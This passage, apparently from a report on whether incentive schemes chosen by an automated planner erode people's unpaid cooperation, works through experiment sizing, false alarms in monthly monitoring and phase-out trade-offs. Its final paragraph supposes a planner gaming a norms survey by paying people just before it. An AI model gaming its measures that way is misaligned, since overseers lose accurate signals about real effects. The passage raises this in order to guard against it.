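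But players in a group influence one another, so four people in one group provide less information than four people in separate groups. The intraclass correlation measures how alike group members are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the sample must be 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, or about 331 people (83 groups) per condition. Other assumptions give quite different numbers.

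| Loss to detect (standard deviations) | Intraclass correlation | People per condition | Groups per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 331 | 83 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 488 | 123 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 1,326 | 332 |

After 30 rounds together, group members may well be more alike than a correlation of 0.3 implies, so the researchers should first estimate the correlation in a pilot study. If each player has a 5% chance of dropping out, about 19% of groups will lose at least one member, so each condition should start with about 102 groups to finish with 83. Including both control conditions, the study needs 306 groups of four, or 1,224 people. This is feasible, since Koster and colleagues recruited 2,508 people for their main comparisons.

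Finding no difference would not prove the rule is harmless. With 83 groups per condition, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.21 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, so even if the estimate were zero, a loss of up to that size would still be plausible. The session would also last only a few hours at most. To detect slower erosion, the researchers would have to invite the same people back every week for months to play under the same rule before removing it.

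### Acting on a warning

Whoever oversees the planner should decide what counts as a warning before seeing any results, because bad news about a popular program is easy to explain away. They might agree not to expand an incentive if unpaid cooperation falls 0.15 standard deviations below the holdout's, and to start phasing it out if the gap reaches 0.3. These limits should apply to the total change since the incentive began, not each month's change.

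Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Even if an incentive does no harm, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. Over 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The overseers can set a stricter threshold for each test, or respond to a first warning by running a larger test on new people.

The best response depends on what has eroded. If people underestimate how much others cooperate, publishing accurate figures may be enough. If employers no longer dare to make generous offers, someone could insure them against losses on the first few offers. Neither measure would do much to restore a weakened motive, which may recover only if the planner removes the incentive.

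Phasing an incentive out slowly prolongs the erosion that ending it at once would stop. In the two-variable illustration, an incentive of 5 lowers the motive from 10 to 4.1 over 40 rounds. If the planner then ends the incentive at once, the motive recovers to 5.4 over the next 50 rounds. If the planner instead reduces the incentive evenly to zero over those 50 rounds, the motive falls further, to 3.2, and recovers only to 3.5 by the end. Cooperation is higher on average during the slow phase-out, so the planner has to choose between a smoother transition and a faster recovery. The illustration leaves out any resentment at a sudden cut. A planner with many towns could randomize the pace and find out which pace works better.

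The overseers must also decide in advance how long a drop in cooperation they will accept. In the illustration, the score is cooperation minus the cost of the incentive. Ten rounds after the incentive ends, the score is 4.4, compared with 6.0 if the incentive had stayed, so anyone who reviewed the decision then would bring the incentive back. A blood bank can't wait months for donors to recover their enthusiasm, but it could end the incentive in one region at a time and bring in blood from the others.

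Finally, the measures used to detect erosion should stay out of the planner's training score. A planner rewarded for good answers to a survey about norms might learn to pay people just before the survey, which would improve the answers without strengthening the norm. Developers who want to penalize a planner for weakening motives can train it on some measures and reserve others for testing. But if a company builds twenty versions of a planner and releases the one with the best results on a reserved survey, it has tuned the planner to that survey without training on it. It then needs another test that played no part in the choice.
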